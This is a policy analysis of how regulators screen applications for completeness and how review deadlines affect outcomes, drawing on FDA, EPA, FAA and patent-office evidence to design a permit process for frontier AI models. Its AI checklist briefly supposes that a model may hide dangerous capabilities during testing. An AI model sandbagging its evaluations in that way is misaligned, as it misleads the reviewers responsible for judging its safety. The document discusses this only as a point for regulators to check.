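The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 60 days to decide whether to "file" a new drug application. Under federal regulations (eCFR), filing means that the application is "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review". The FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2025), a manual for the staff who make this decision, separates filing issues from review issues. A filing issue is an obvious defect that makes an application impossible to review, such as a missing safety summary or a dataset that nobody can open. A review issue requires deeper judgement, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Staff may refuse to file an application only over filing issues, but according to the manual, many problems fit neither category neatly and the decision often depends on the size of the gap.

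Specialists in each discipline check their part of the application. They sort the gaps into those the company could easily correct, such as an incomplete form, and more serious ones, such as a missing analysis of the main trial result. If there are only a few small gaps, staff tell the company early and set a deadline for fixing them. If there is also a serious one, they wait and list all the gaps in a refusal letter, which must go out by day 60. The company then has 30 days to request a meeting. If it still disagrees after the meeting, it can insist on a full review, which the FDA calls filing over protest. After a refusal, the FDA refunds only 75% of the application fee, and a company that files again must pay the full fee, so refiling costs about $1.2 million extra, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Refuse-to-File Letter for mRNA-based Vaccine BLA* (2026), a law firm's client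 alert.

Other agencies use shorter or looser versions.

| Application | Time to screen | If the agency doesn't respond | Time for the full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug (FDA) | 60 days | Application goes to review | 10 months from filing for a standard review of a new compound, 6 for a priority one |
| Medical device similar to one on sale (FDA) | 15 days | Submission goes to review | 90-day target, not counting pauses |
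| Air pollution operating permit (Clean Air Act) | 60 days | Application counts as complete | 18 months |
| Building development (California) | 30 days | Application counts as complete | Depends on the environmental review |
| Rocket launch (Federal Aviation Administration) | No fixed limit in the rule | Application waits | 180 days, not counting pauses |

For devices, the FDA publishes acceptance checklists and tells the company within the 15 days which elements are missing. State and local agencies issue most Clean Air Act operating permits, under rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. A factory that files a complete application on time not only enters the queue for review but can generally keep running legally until the agency decides. A similar rule for AI would suit models already in use when a permit law takes effect, but extending it to new models would defeat the purpose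 of requiring permission first.

California's Permit Streamlining Act puts the tightest limits on the agency. Local governments must publish their lists of required information in advance, and if they find an application incomplete, they must identify what is missing. Each resubmission starts another 30-day review period, but the agency may not then demand items it left off its first list of missing items. After accepting the application, it can ask the applicant to clarify or correct information but generally cannot add requirements.

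The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has more discretion. It accepts a launch application once staff judge it "complete enough" to begin their review, even if some information is missing. If they later need more information, they can pause the 180-day review period. This lets them start work on an unusual rocket before every analysis is finished, but it makes the start date partly negotiable. Launch companies have complained that long consultations before acceptance don't count toward the 180 days.

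### Filing in stages

Most agencies offer meetings before an applicant files, and some accept an application in modules, checking each for completeness as it arrives. In a rolling review, staff also begin to assess the early modules before the applicant has finished the last ones. The FDA allows this for some drugs for serious diseases, although the formal review clock starts only when the application is complete. The FAA can approve a plan for filing a launch application in increments and decide on the parts as it goes.

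For ordinary drug applications, the FDA is stricter. Under its manual, building up an application piecemeal after submission is "unacceptable". For new compounds and biological drugs, the company and the agency may agree at a meeting beforehand that certain minor components can arrive up to 30 days late. If they don't arrive by then, the FDA refuses the whole application. It can also accept the part of an application that covers one disease and refuse the part that covers another. A newer pilot, Split Real Time Application Review, tests wider use of staged submission. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records that the agency had assessed the requests to join the pilot but had not yet summarised its findings.

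Staging saves time when a module is finished early and later work is unlikely to change it. A drug company can often describe its factory while the last patients are still in the trial. An AI developer could similarly file its security arrangements and its procedure for reporting incidents while a model is still in training. Capability test results are poorly suited to early filing, because further training can change them and the reviewers would have to start again. The developer could instead file the test plan early and the results at the end.

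Agreeing on a plan early makes it harder for reviewers to change their minds later. If they approve a set of biological weapons tests in March and a better test appears in June, the developer will reasonably object to being held to the new one. But if reviewers can reopen everything, early filing gives the developer little certainty. One compromise is to treat acceptance of a module as a finding that it is readable and complete, and to let reviewers reopen its substance only when the model has changed or they can point to new evidence.

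Evidence on staged submission is limited. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016), an FDA-commissioned evaluation, found that drugs under rolling review won approval on the first attempt more often than others, but the difference was either not statistically significant or based on too few cases to test. These drugs also tend to treat serious diseases with few alternatives, which gives reviewers a separate reason to work towards a quick approval.

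The same evaluation found that companies of all sizes wanted earlier advice on how to structure an application, while some FDA teams thought a meeting before the data existed was premature. For some urgent drugs, it seemed to help when the company met with reviewers about a month after submission and walked them through its datasets. In about a quarter of its refusal letters between 2008 and 2017, the FDA mentioned earlier advice that the company had not followed.

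### Refusals, approvals and time

That figure comes from *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021). Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues worked at the FDA and could read letters that the agency normally keeps confidential. Of the 2,475 applications they studied from those ten years, the FDA refused to file 98, or 4%. The rate was 6.2% for new drug applications and 1.9% for requests to extend an approved drug to a new use or group of patients. Most of the 644 reasons given in the letters (84.5%) were scientific, and the rest concerned organisation or legal requirements.

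Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, after a median of 182 days. By July 2019 the FDA had approved 38 of those, a median of 784 days after the original submission. Another 37 applications had still not been resubmitted a median of more than six years after the refusal. Some of those drugs probably didn't work or weren't safe, while others may have been useful drugs whose makers gave up. The study doesn't separate these two groups, so it can't show how many refusals were wrongful. More recently, the FDA put the average delay before resubmission at 426 days for drugs with a new active ingredient. That figure covers only one type of drug, and a few very long delays can pull an average far above the median.

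The FDA argues that refusing a weak application early can speed up its eventual approval, because the company starts fixing it at day 60 instead of after a full review. As a rough example, suppose a standard application takes 12 months from receipt, including screening, and the company needs six months to fill a gap. If the FDA refuses to file the application, approval takes about 20 months (two for screening, six to fill the gap and 12 for the new application). If the FDA accepts it and turns it down at month 12, approval takes up to 24 months, because the company needs six months to fill the gap and the second review can take six more. But if the company could have filled the gap during the first review, approval would have come at month 12.

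The refusal therefore brings approval forward by four months if the application would have failed its first review, and delays it by eight months if it would have passed. On average, refusal speeds approval only when the chance of failure is more than two-thirds. This ignores the reviewers' hours that a refusal frees for other applications. The FDA may well reserve refusals for applications that weak. Four companies filed over protest and none won approval after the full review, but four cases are too few to establish much, and the same agency made both decisions. Chahal and colleagues did not test this by comparing refused applications with similar ones that the FDA accepted.

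In October 2012, the FDA made a larger change to its procedure for new compounds and biological drugs. It started the review clock at the 60-day filing date instead of on receipt, and added two meetings with the company during the review. Eastern Research Group compared 171 applications under the new procedure with 219 from the previous five years. The share approved on the first attempt rose from 54.8% to 79.5%. The median time from receipt to first-attempt approval also rose, from 10 to 12 months for standard reviews and from 6 to 7.9 months for priority reviews.

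It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new procedure. First-attempt approvals had already risen from 40% of applications received in fiscal year 2008 to 72.9% in 2012, and they fell to 71.4% in the procedure's first year before rising again. The extra meetings and the two additional months began at the same time as the change to the clock, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of screening. The meetings also left reviewers less time to read applications, though most reviewers considered the burden manageable.

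Later figures show no lasting upward trend, though they cover a broader group of drugs and aren't exactly comparable with the earlier series. According to the FDA, the share of standard applications approved on the first attempt went from 66% for those received in fiscal year 2015 to 50% in 2020 and 68% in 2024. The share for priority applications fell from 85% in 2015 to 76% in 2024. The 2024 figures are preliminary. The median time to approval for standard applications was 11.7 months in 2016 and an estimated 12 months in 2025.

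Neither study links completeness review to safety. They did not compare injuries or product withdrawals, and a higher rate of first-attempt approval could reflect better applications, more helpful reviewers or more lenient ones. Completeness review could plausibly make decisions safer, since 36.9% of the refusal letters identified gaps in the safety evidence, and reviewers can't weigh evidence they don't have. But reviewers might have noticed the same gaps a few months later anyway. The added chance of catching a dangerous product (Δs in the break-even test) could therefore be close to zero, in which case the time saved would have to justify the step.

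### How screening goes wrong

A completeness review can turn into a decision on the merits, made in 60 days without the full review such a decision normally receives. When the FDA proposed acceptance criteria for medical device submissions, companies generally supported the policy, but some thought parts of it strayed into substantive review, according to Medtech Insight's *Industry Says FDA's "Refuse To Accept" 510(k) Guidance Is Too Subjective*.

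A clearer example came in February 2026, when the FDA refused to file Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine. Its only stated reason was that the company had compared its vaccine with one that was not the best available standard of care. The agency therefore did not consider the trial "adequate and well-controlled" and called the application inadequate "on its face". King & Spalding called the decision extraordinary because the FDA had not historically judged the quality of the science at this stage. The director of the FDA's vaccine centre signed the refusal letter himself, although the head of the office reviewing the product normally does this.

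The FDA's drug centre, which did not handle the vaccine, treats the acceptability of a trial's design as a review issue unless staff have already told the company the design is unacceptable. The vaccine centre reasoned similarly in its letter, writing that the refusal was consistent with advice given before the study. Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, told NPR's *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* (2026) that the agency had said the company could submit and that it would review the submission. Both accounts could be true, since officials might have preferred a different comparison and still agreed to look at the results. An agency could prevent many such disputes by putting its advice in writing and stating whether ignoring it would block filing or only count against the product later.

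About a week after Moderna made the letter public, the FDA agreed to review an amended application. The company had promised a further study once the vaccine was on sale. In August the agency approved the vaccine for adults aged 50 and over, according to CBS News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initial pushback*. The approval suggests that the original trial was reviewable, which is all a completeness check is supposed to establish. It doesn't prove that the refusal was baseless, because the application had changed. The harm also went beyond the delay. A researcher told NPR that the FDA's actions, together with cuts to federal research funding, had frightened off investors in smaller mRNA companies.

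Moderna could contest the refusal in public because it chose to release the letter. Chahal and colleagues found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters before approval, and never released one in full. The FDA generally can't disclose letters about unapproved drugs, so other companies can't learn from them and outsiders can't see whether staff are judging an application's merits during the completeness review. In October 2025 the agency published its internal filing checklists, which should help applicants avoid the more obvious mistakes. An AI agency could also publish each refusal, after removing trade secrets and any detail that would help someone misuse the model.

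Repeated requests for information are harder to detect than a single bad refusal. An agency that is short of staff can gain time by finding one more gap whenever an application returns, particularly if each return restarts the clock. California's ban on new items in later rounds addresses this, though officials can still find the same item inadequate twice. For AI, the ban could also stop a reviewer from asking about a serious new hazard they might learn of between rounds. A permit law could allow an exception for that case and require a senior official to sign a statement of what had changed.

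Applicants can also exploit the process by putting something under every heading, whatever its quality. To guard against this, the FDA's manual says that if a company explains why it left out a required study, staff must consider whether the explanation is adequate before they accept the application. Staff also try to open the data files, and they treat an unreadable section as missing. These checks make it harder for an application with little content to pass, but they require more judgement, which brings back the risk that staff will decide the merits early.

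Finally, screening can make an agency look faster without getting applicants a decision any sooner. If the clock stops at refusal and restarts with a new application, the agency can meet all its targets while an applicant waits two years. Delays can also move to the meetings held before an application. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA aimed to hold Type B meetings, which include pre-application meetings, within 60 days of a request. By the end of that year it had missed this target for 139 of the 838 meetings with a result, although it met most of its targets for reviewing applications. An AI agency should therefore report the total time from a developer's first meeting request to the final decision and, separately, how much of that time the developer spent preparing answers.

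### A checklist for a frontier model

Regulators can sharpen the FDA's distinction between filing issues and review issues for AI by asking who can check each item. In the draft below, a clerk compares the application with the list without judging whether the model is safe. Software could do much of this when the developer uploads the files. The last column lists questions for the technical review.

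| Item | What a clerk can verify | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The application gives a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and lists its system instructions, tools and filters. Every test report names the version tested. | Whether differences between the tested version and the release version could change the results |
| Intended access | The developer states who will use the model, whether they can download or retrain it, and which tools it can operate. | Whether the tests and safeguards suit that kind of access |
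| Capability tests | There is a report for each hazard on the agency's list, with the method, number of attempts, full results and readable logs. | Whether testers tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities, and whether the model may have hidden them |
| Safeguard tests | The reports name the testers and give their hours, their level of access, the attacks they tried and how often these worked. | Whether a skilled attacker would do better, and how much harm a successful attack would allow |
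| Known failures | A senior manager has signed a dated list of incidents and unresolved problems, or a statement that there are none. | Whether the list is plausible, and whether any failure points to a wider fault |
| Monitoring plan | The plan names the people on duty, what they record, what triggers a report, and how they would restrict or shut down the model. | Whether monitoring would detect serious misuse in time for them to act |

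Under this division, an application is incomplete only if it fails a test in the middle column. A capability report with 20 attempts passes the clerk's check if the agency's list sets no minimum, even when an expert would want 2,000. If experts keep finding such reports useless, the agency should add a minimum to the published list, so that it applies equally to every later applicant. Experts could still skim an application during the screening period and send the developer an early list of concerns, but those concerns would not delay the start of the clock.

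The version check matters more for AI than for drugs, because developers can alter a model up to the day of release. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. By comparing fingerprints, a clerk can confirm in minutes that the tested model is the one in the application. If they differ, the developer should have to list the changes and explain why the old results still apply. The clerk would check that the explanation is included, and an expert would judge whether it is sound.

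Screening can do least to verify the list of known failures, since a clerk can't see what a developer left out. The signature helps mainly by making a named person responsible for a false statement, which gives investigators somewhere to start if an omission comes to light. The monitoring plan also needs a different form for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so the developer can't watch every copy or shut it down. The checklist should therefore require the developer to state what it will still be able to observe and which safeguards will keep working after someone retrains the model.

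## Statutory deadlines and what happens when they pass

A deadline protects applicants from an agency that would rather not decide. How much it protects them depends on how the law counts the days and what happens when the agency misses the deadline. In some systems the applicant keeps waiting, while in others the applicant gets the permit automatically, so an understaffed agency lets products through without finishing the review.

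### How a review clock runs

The clock can start when an application arrives or when staff accept it as complete. After that, systems differ mainly in whether the clock can stop. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess most new drugs, but only days when the agency is working on the file count. Around day 120, reviewers send the company a list of questions, and the clock stops until the answers arrive, often months later. A company can therefore wait well over a year for an opinion even when the agency meets its deadline. The FDA doesn't stop its clock for ordinary questions about a drug, but it can extend the deadline by three months if the company submits a large amount of new data during the review.

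Stopping the clock is fair when reviewers really are waiting for the applicant, who could otherwise use up the agency's time by answering slowly. But it also lets staff gain time by asking another question. A permit law could limit the number of stops and restart the clock on the day the answer arrives. Staff who found the answer inadequate would then have to say so in the decision, where the applicant could challenge it.

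An agency meets its deadline by making a decision, even if it doesn't approve the application. When the FDA isn't satisfied with a drug application, it sends a letter listing the faults, and that letter counts as meeting the deadline. If the company resubmits the application, a new deadline of two or six months applies, depending on how much has changed.

### What can follow a missed deadline

When an agency misses a statutory deadline, often nothing happens. Mastrodimos (2023) calls agency delay a chronic problem and counts more than 1,400 statutory deadlines that US federal agencies failed to meet. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, also observe that agencies regularly miss the deadlines Congress sets for new rules and sometimes never issue the rules.

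A mild consequence of missing a deadline is having to report the delay. If the Federal Aviation Administration takes more than 180 days to decide on a rocket launch licence, it must notify two committees of Congress in writing within 30 days. Reporting takes little work and doesn't push anyone to approve an unsafe rocket, but it only works if the committees care about the delay.

Financial consequences put more pressure on an agency to meet its deadlines. The law can make the agency refund the fee when it decides an application late, as US chemicals law does, or tie all its fee income to its overall performance, as in US drug review. A refund gives the applicant a little compensation. Tying all fee income to performance affects how managers run the agency, because they could lose staff after a bad year.

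An applicant can also ask a court to order a decision. The Administrative Procedure Act lets federal courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". According to Open Casebook, such suits are very hard to win unless a statute sets a specific deadline, because judges are reluctant to rearrange an agency's priorities. A court that does step in will normally order the agency to decide by a certain date but won't tell it what to decide. Applicants who win such an order may move ahead of others who have waited just as long.

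Deemed approval gives the applicant the strongest protection and puts the most risk on the public. The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, when a new drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until reports of the birth defects reached the United States. These repeated requests for information were her main defence against automatic approval, though they are usually a sign of a badly run agency. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a drug needed the FDA's express approval. OpenAI's proposal to let a model ship when government testing runs late would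 put CAISI's reviewers under pressure similar to Kelsey's.

Some laws limit deemed approval. Under California's Permit Streamlining Act, an agency's failure to decide on a building project in time counts as approval only if the public has had the notice that the law requires, so neighbours at least learn of the project first. The applicant may give that notice itself, and the agency then has 60 more days to decide.

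Under deemed refusal, a missed deadline counts as a refusal. In England, a developer whose local council doesn't decide a planning application in time can appeal to central government. This gives the applicant something to challenge without letting the project go ahead. But the people who hear the appeal have to study a file that the council may not have assessed properly, and they can build up a backlog of their own.

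| What follows a missed deadline | Example | Who bears the risk or cost of lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Many deadlines for US federal agencies | Applicant |
| Report | Rocket launch licences | Applicant, with some embarrassment for the agency |
| Lost fee | New chemicals in the United States since 2016 | Applicant, with some loss to the agency |
| Court order to decide | Suits under the Administrative Procedure Act | Applicant until the court rules, then others in the queue |
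| Deemed approval | US drugs before 1962, new chemicals before 2016 | Public |
| Deemed refusal | Planning applications in England | Applicant, who gains a right to appeal |

### How agencies respond to deadlines

The main study of how deadlines affect US agencies is *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008). It assembled data on deadlines set by Congress and the courts, and found that they generally speed up agency action, but only modestly. Deadlines tend to fall on the more important actions, and a handful of agencies face most of them. Since a deadline doesn't bring new staff, an agency meets it partly by taking people off work that has no deadline. A permit deadline could therefore slow down the monitoring of systems already in use, and data on permit processing times would not show this.

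Deadlines also affect which procedures agencies use. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies working to a deadline were more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. Many courts excuse an agency that skips a required procedure because a statute left it too little time, and some courts also review the substance of the decision less strictly. Other courts treat a deadline as a reason to let a lawsuit against the agency proceed. A legislature that wants both a short deadline and public comment should therefore state in the statute that an agency must hold the comment period even if it is running late.

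Most of this evidence concerns rules, which an agency often writes on its own initiative. A deadline may have more effect on permits, because an applicant is waiting for the decision and has every reason to complain if it is late. Drug reviews provide much better evidence on the effect of permit deadlines.

### Drug approvals just before the deadline

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the FDA its first drug review deadlines tied to funding. Companies agreed to pay fees that would fund more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and within 12 months for others. The 1997 renewal shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months. If the agency missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

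*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows how strongly the FDA responded. Using data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, it estimates the chance in each month of review that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting. For priority drugs under the new law, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and 12 times as high as in the eighth. Before 1992, it had been lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, the chance peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month ten after the deadline changed to ten months. This shift is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

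Approvals also fell after the deadline. Once the FDA had missed the target for a drug, that drug could no longer count towards the yearly total, so staff had less reason to hurry with it than with one whose deadline was still ahead. A single all-or-nothing deadline can therefore leave applicants whose decisions are already overdue worst off. A law could avoid this by making the consequence grow with each further month of delay.

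There is much more dispute about whether the rush made approvals more dangerous. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a March 2008 paper by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal on safety grounds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds were 4.4 times as high for a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label, and 3.3 times as high for the manufacturer discontinuing at least one dosage form. All three estimates were imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

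The FDA replied that it could not replicate the figures. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter published revised numbers in July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a black-box warning or a withdrawal), compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many.

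Judging by the rounded percentages, the correction reduced the odds ratio for these severe problems from about 5 to a little over 3. The percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so much of the result depends on the disputed classification of four or five drugs.

The FDA's point about the vast majority of approvals seems to conflict with Carpenter's revised figures, which put only 28% of drugs near a deadline. Repeat reviews may explain the difference. A drug that the FDA turns down at month ten and approves at month 18 has probably met a second deadline, for its resubmission. Carpenter and colleagues count from the first submission, so they would place this drug among the approvals at "other times". If deadline pressure does cause errors, mixing the groups this way would make the measured effect too small.

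The 2012 study examined safety again, using 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It controlled for the disease a drug treats, its priority status, how many drugs for that disease already existed and how many earlier approvals the company had. For drugs approved in the two months before the deadline, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high. These drugs also had more safety alerts. The odds ratio for discontinued dosage forms was 1.54, which was no longer statistically significant. The standard error for withdrawals implies an odds ratio between roughly 1.5 and 32, so the larger dataset did little to narrow down the size of the effect.

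The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this version too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argued that the dataset contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out other obvious factors that could explain the pattern. When they corrected the data and added such factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), by a partly overlapping group of FDA staff, used the agency's internal records to study 219 drugs and found no association between the timing of a review and later safety problems. Only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received a new black-box warning, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The FDA staff were also studying their own agency's decisions, although they had better access to the records than anyone outside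 it.

### Whether deadlines cause errors or collect hard cases

Even if the association is real, the deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, but they will argue until the last week about one with a worrying side effect. Drugs approved near the deadline would then be more dangerous even if nobody rushed. In CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, rejected the idea of rushing. She said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one if it had doubts about safety.

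The FDA can meet the deadline by refusing a drug. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal often just returns the work to the company and puts the agency's reputation at much less risk than a bad approval. A hurried reviewer may therefore refuse good drugs as well as approve bad ones. Refusals of good drugs would not show up in any of these studies, because they cover only drugs that the FDA eventually approved.

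The 2012 study tried to account for hard cases by matching near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and by comparing them with drugs that had spent about as long in review before 1992, when no such deadline applied. The results varied somewhat with the method but generally pointed the same way. The comparison with earlier drugs is less reassuring than it looks, because the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a drug in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. A drug approved in 12 months at that time was probably an unusually easy case. The study acknowledges that no analysis of this kind can rule out unmeasured differences.

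Priority drugs are one source of such differences. Doctors and regulators accept more inherent risk from them because they treat serious conditions, as FDA officials explain in an article from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. In the 2017 study, drugs with priority review were 3.51 times as likely as others to receive a later black-box warning. But the 2012 study controlled for priority status and still found a deadline effect.

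Calendar dates offer another test of the idea, because they have nothing to do with how difficult a particular drug is to review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.64% came in December, more than twice an even monthly share. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and just before national holidays such as Thanksgiving or the Chinese New Year. Cohen, Gurun and Li found no quota or reporting rule that explained this, and think regulators were trying to meet informal targets for how much they finish by a familiar date.

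Drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, and Cohen and colleagues found the strongest association for those that went through the process fastest. Drugs that are hard to assess aren't especially likely to come up for decision in December, so this evidence is less open to the objection about hard cases. The objection still applies to some extent, because staff choose which files to finish before a holiday and which to leave until January. The finding also suggests that some rushing would continue without statutory deadlines.

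*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 fee law. This doesn't rule out that deadlines made some approvals much more dangerous. Suppose deadlines raised the risk of a severe problem from 5% to 15% for 28% of drugs. The overall rate would rise only from 5% to 7.8%, and a comparison of a few hundred drugs from each period could easily miss this. Having more reviewers might also have made other approvals safer, offsetting some of the harm from deadlines.

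Reviewers might not have found the problems even with more time. The drugs approved near the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Schick, Miller and colleagues conclude that the problems they studied generally could not be detected from the data available at review. Extra review time can't reveal a side effect that the trials were too small to show, though it could lead to a clearer warning label or a demand for another trial.

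Rushing seems most likely to do damage at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the US health department, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications and described a rush to finish drug labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult an advisory committee of outside experts about drugs reviewed under the deadline law than about earlier drugs. It also appeared to consult committees less often about drugs it approved near a deadline, but that result was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

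Deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. The evidence that they made approvals more dangerous is suggestive. The calendar study strengthens it, but the best estimates still rest on a small number of withdrawn drugs. An agency could reduce the risk fairly easily by setting an earlier internal date for agreeing on warnings and conditions, so that staff don't settle them in the final days. Cohen and colleagues also propose that agencies spread approvals more evenly over the year, or hold back some of the approvals made in busy periods and review them again before they become final.

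### What patients gained from faster approval

A deadline that causes some errors can still be worthwhile if the time it saves is valuable enough. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two co-authors estimated that getting drugs to market sooner under the fee law was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and producers, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They compared this with an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies had submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons.

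The gains are economic estimates of what drug sales were worth, converted to life-years at $100,000 each, rather than a count of people who lived longer. They include producers' profits. Without those profits, the gain to consumers was $7 billion to $20 billion, or 70,000 to 200,000 life-years at the same rate. That still exceeds the estimated loss, though only by a small margin at the low end.

The estimate of losses is also open to question. Carpenter and colleagues associate each safety withdrawal with 29,741 additional reports of side effects in patients who died. A few extra withdrawals on that scale could offset much of the gain. But a report records only a suspicion that the drug contributed to a death, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that these numbers are merely suggestive. The estimates of gains and losses also measure different things, so one can't simply be subtracted from the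 other.

Philipson and co-authors also evaluated the whole law, which gave the FDA money for reviewers as well as deadlines. Staff in the agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and in the 2012 study higher staffing was associated with faster approvals. The Philipson result therefore supports combining deadlines with funding for more reviewers, and a legislature that copied only the deadlines should not expect the same benefit.

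### Patent examiners with less time

Patents are a cleaner test of what happens when a reviewer has less time. The US Patent and Trademark Office allots each examiner a set number of hours per application, based on the technology and the examiner's grade. The allotment shrinks with each promotion, and senior examiners get roughly half the time junior examiners do. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, 2017) follows individual examiners through a series of these promotions.

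After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. The comparison avoids much of the trouble with hard cases because it follows the same person before and after the change. Examiners also gain experience, but they do so gradually, whereas their time allowance drops at promotion. Some promotions also bring more independence, so lost time may not explain the entire effect.

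Patent law probably explains why hurried examiners err toward granting. To reject an application, an examiner has to find earlier inventions and explain why they rule out a patent, so granting takes less work. In a permit system where the developer must prove that a system is safe, a hurried reviewer could find refusal easier. Legislators who worry about wrongful approvals under a short deadline can therefore reduce them by putting the burden of proof on the applicant, but wrongful refusals would increase.

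In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman also found that patent examiners completed nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before the due date. The rushed reports mainly caused delay, because they needed correcting in later rounds. Patent applications usually go through several rounds before approval, which leaves time for these corrections. A permit procedure could also leave time for corrections by setting the deadline for the first full set of questions well before the deadline for the decision.

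The patent office can also directly change how many hours examiners get for each application. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) estimated that giving examiners more time would save more in later lawsuits and repeat applications than it would cost. The hours available for each file matter more than the deadline, and an agency can add hours without moving the deadline by hiring more people.

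### Two defaults for new chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act has used two opposite defaults for the same kind of decision. Under the original 1976 law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The agency could extend this period by up to 90 days for good cause. If the EPA did nothing before the period ended, the company could start production.

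The law did not require companies to run a basic set of safety tests before notifying the agency. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. EPA scientists mostly estimated a chemical's danger from its similarity to other chemicals. The default gave companies little reason to volunteer data, since the agency found it harder to justify an order without evidence of harm.

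EPA staff screened notices even when the agency let the deadline pass without responding. Within about three weeks, they had usually set aside the notices that raised no concerns. They examined the others more closely, and could ask a company to suspend the review period. Companies often agreed, because the alternative might be an order restricting the chemical. By the time of the 2005 report, the agency had taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 (11%) of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted.

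In June 2016 Congress reversed the default. The review period is still 90 days, with the same possible extension, but the EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before production can begin. If it finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or ban it. It must also issue an order if it has too little information to judge, or if the chemical may present such a risk. If it finds the chemical unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must normally refund the fee, but the company still can't begin production until the EPA makes its finding.

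The refund has put little pressure on the EPA. The fee for an ordinary notice was $16,000 under the agency's 2018 rule, and one late review did not endanger its whole fee income, as missed targets did for the FDA. The new law applied at once to notices already under review, and by early 2017 the backlog had grown to about 600, roughly twice the normal caseload. The EPA announced in August 2017 that it had cleared the backlog, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that from 2017 to 2022 the agency had typically completed fewer than 10% of its new chemical reviews within 90 days. The report attributed part of the delay to poor workforce planning.

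Restrictions became much more common, but their number also depended on who ran the agency. For several years, officials avoided issuing orders for some chemicals by finding them unlikely to cause harm in the use the company described and dealing with other possible uses through separate rules. The EPA ended this practice in March 2021, under a new administration. A duty to make a finding ensures that an official signs a conclusion, but it leaves that official a lot of room to decide what counts as a risk.

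The new restrictions can't all be credited to the change of default, because Congress tightened the safety standard at the same time, and the EPA must now act when it lacks information, whereas before it was only permitted to. We also can't tell from the number of orders how many illnesses they prevented. Chemical companies argue that delay keeps safer substitutes off the market while older, more dangerous chemicals stay in use. This is plausible for some products, but the figures on review times don't measure how many.

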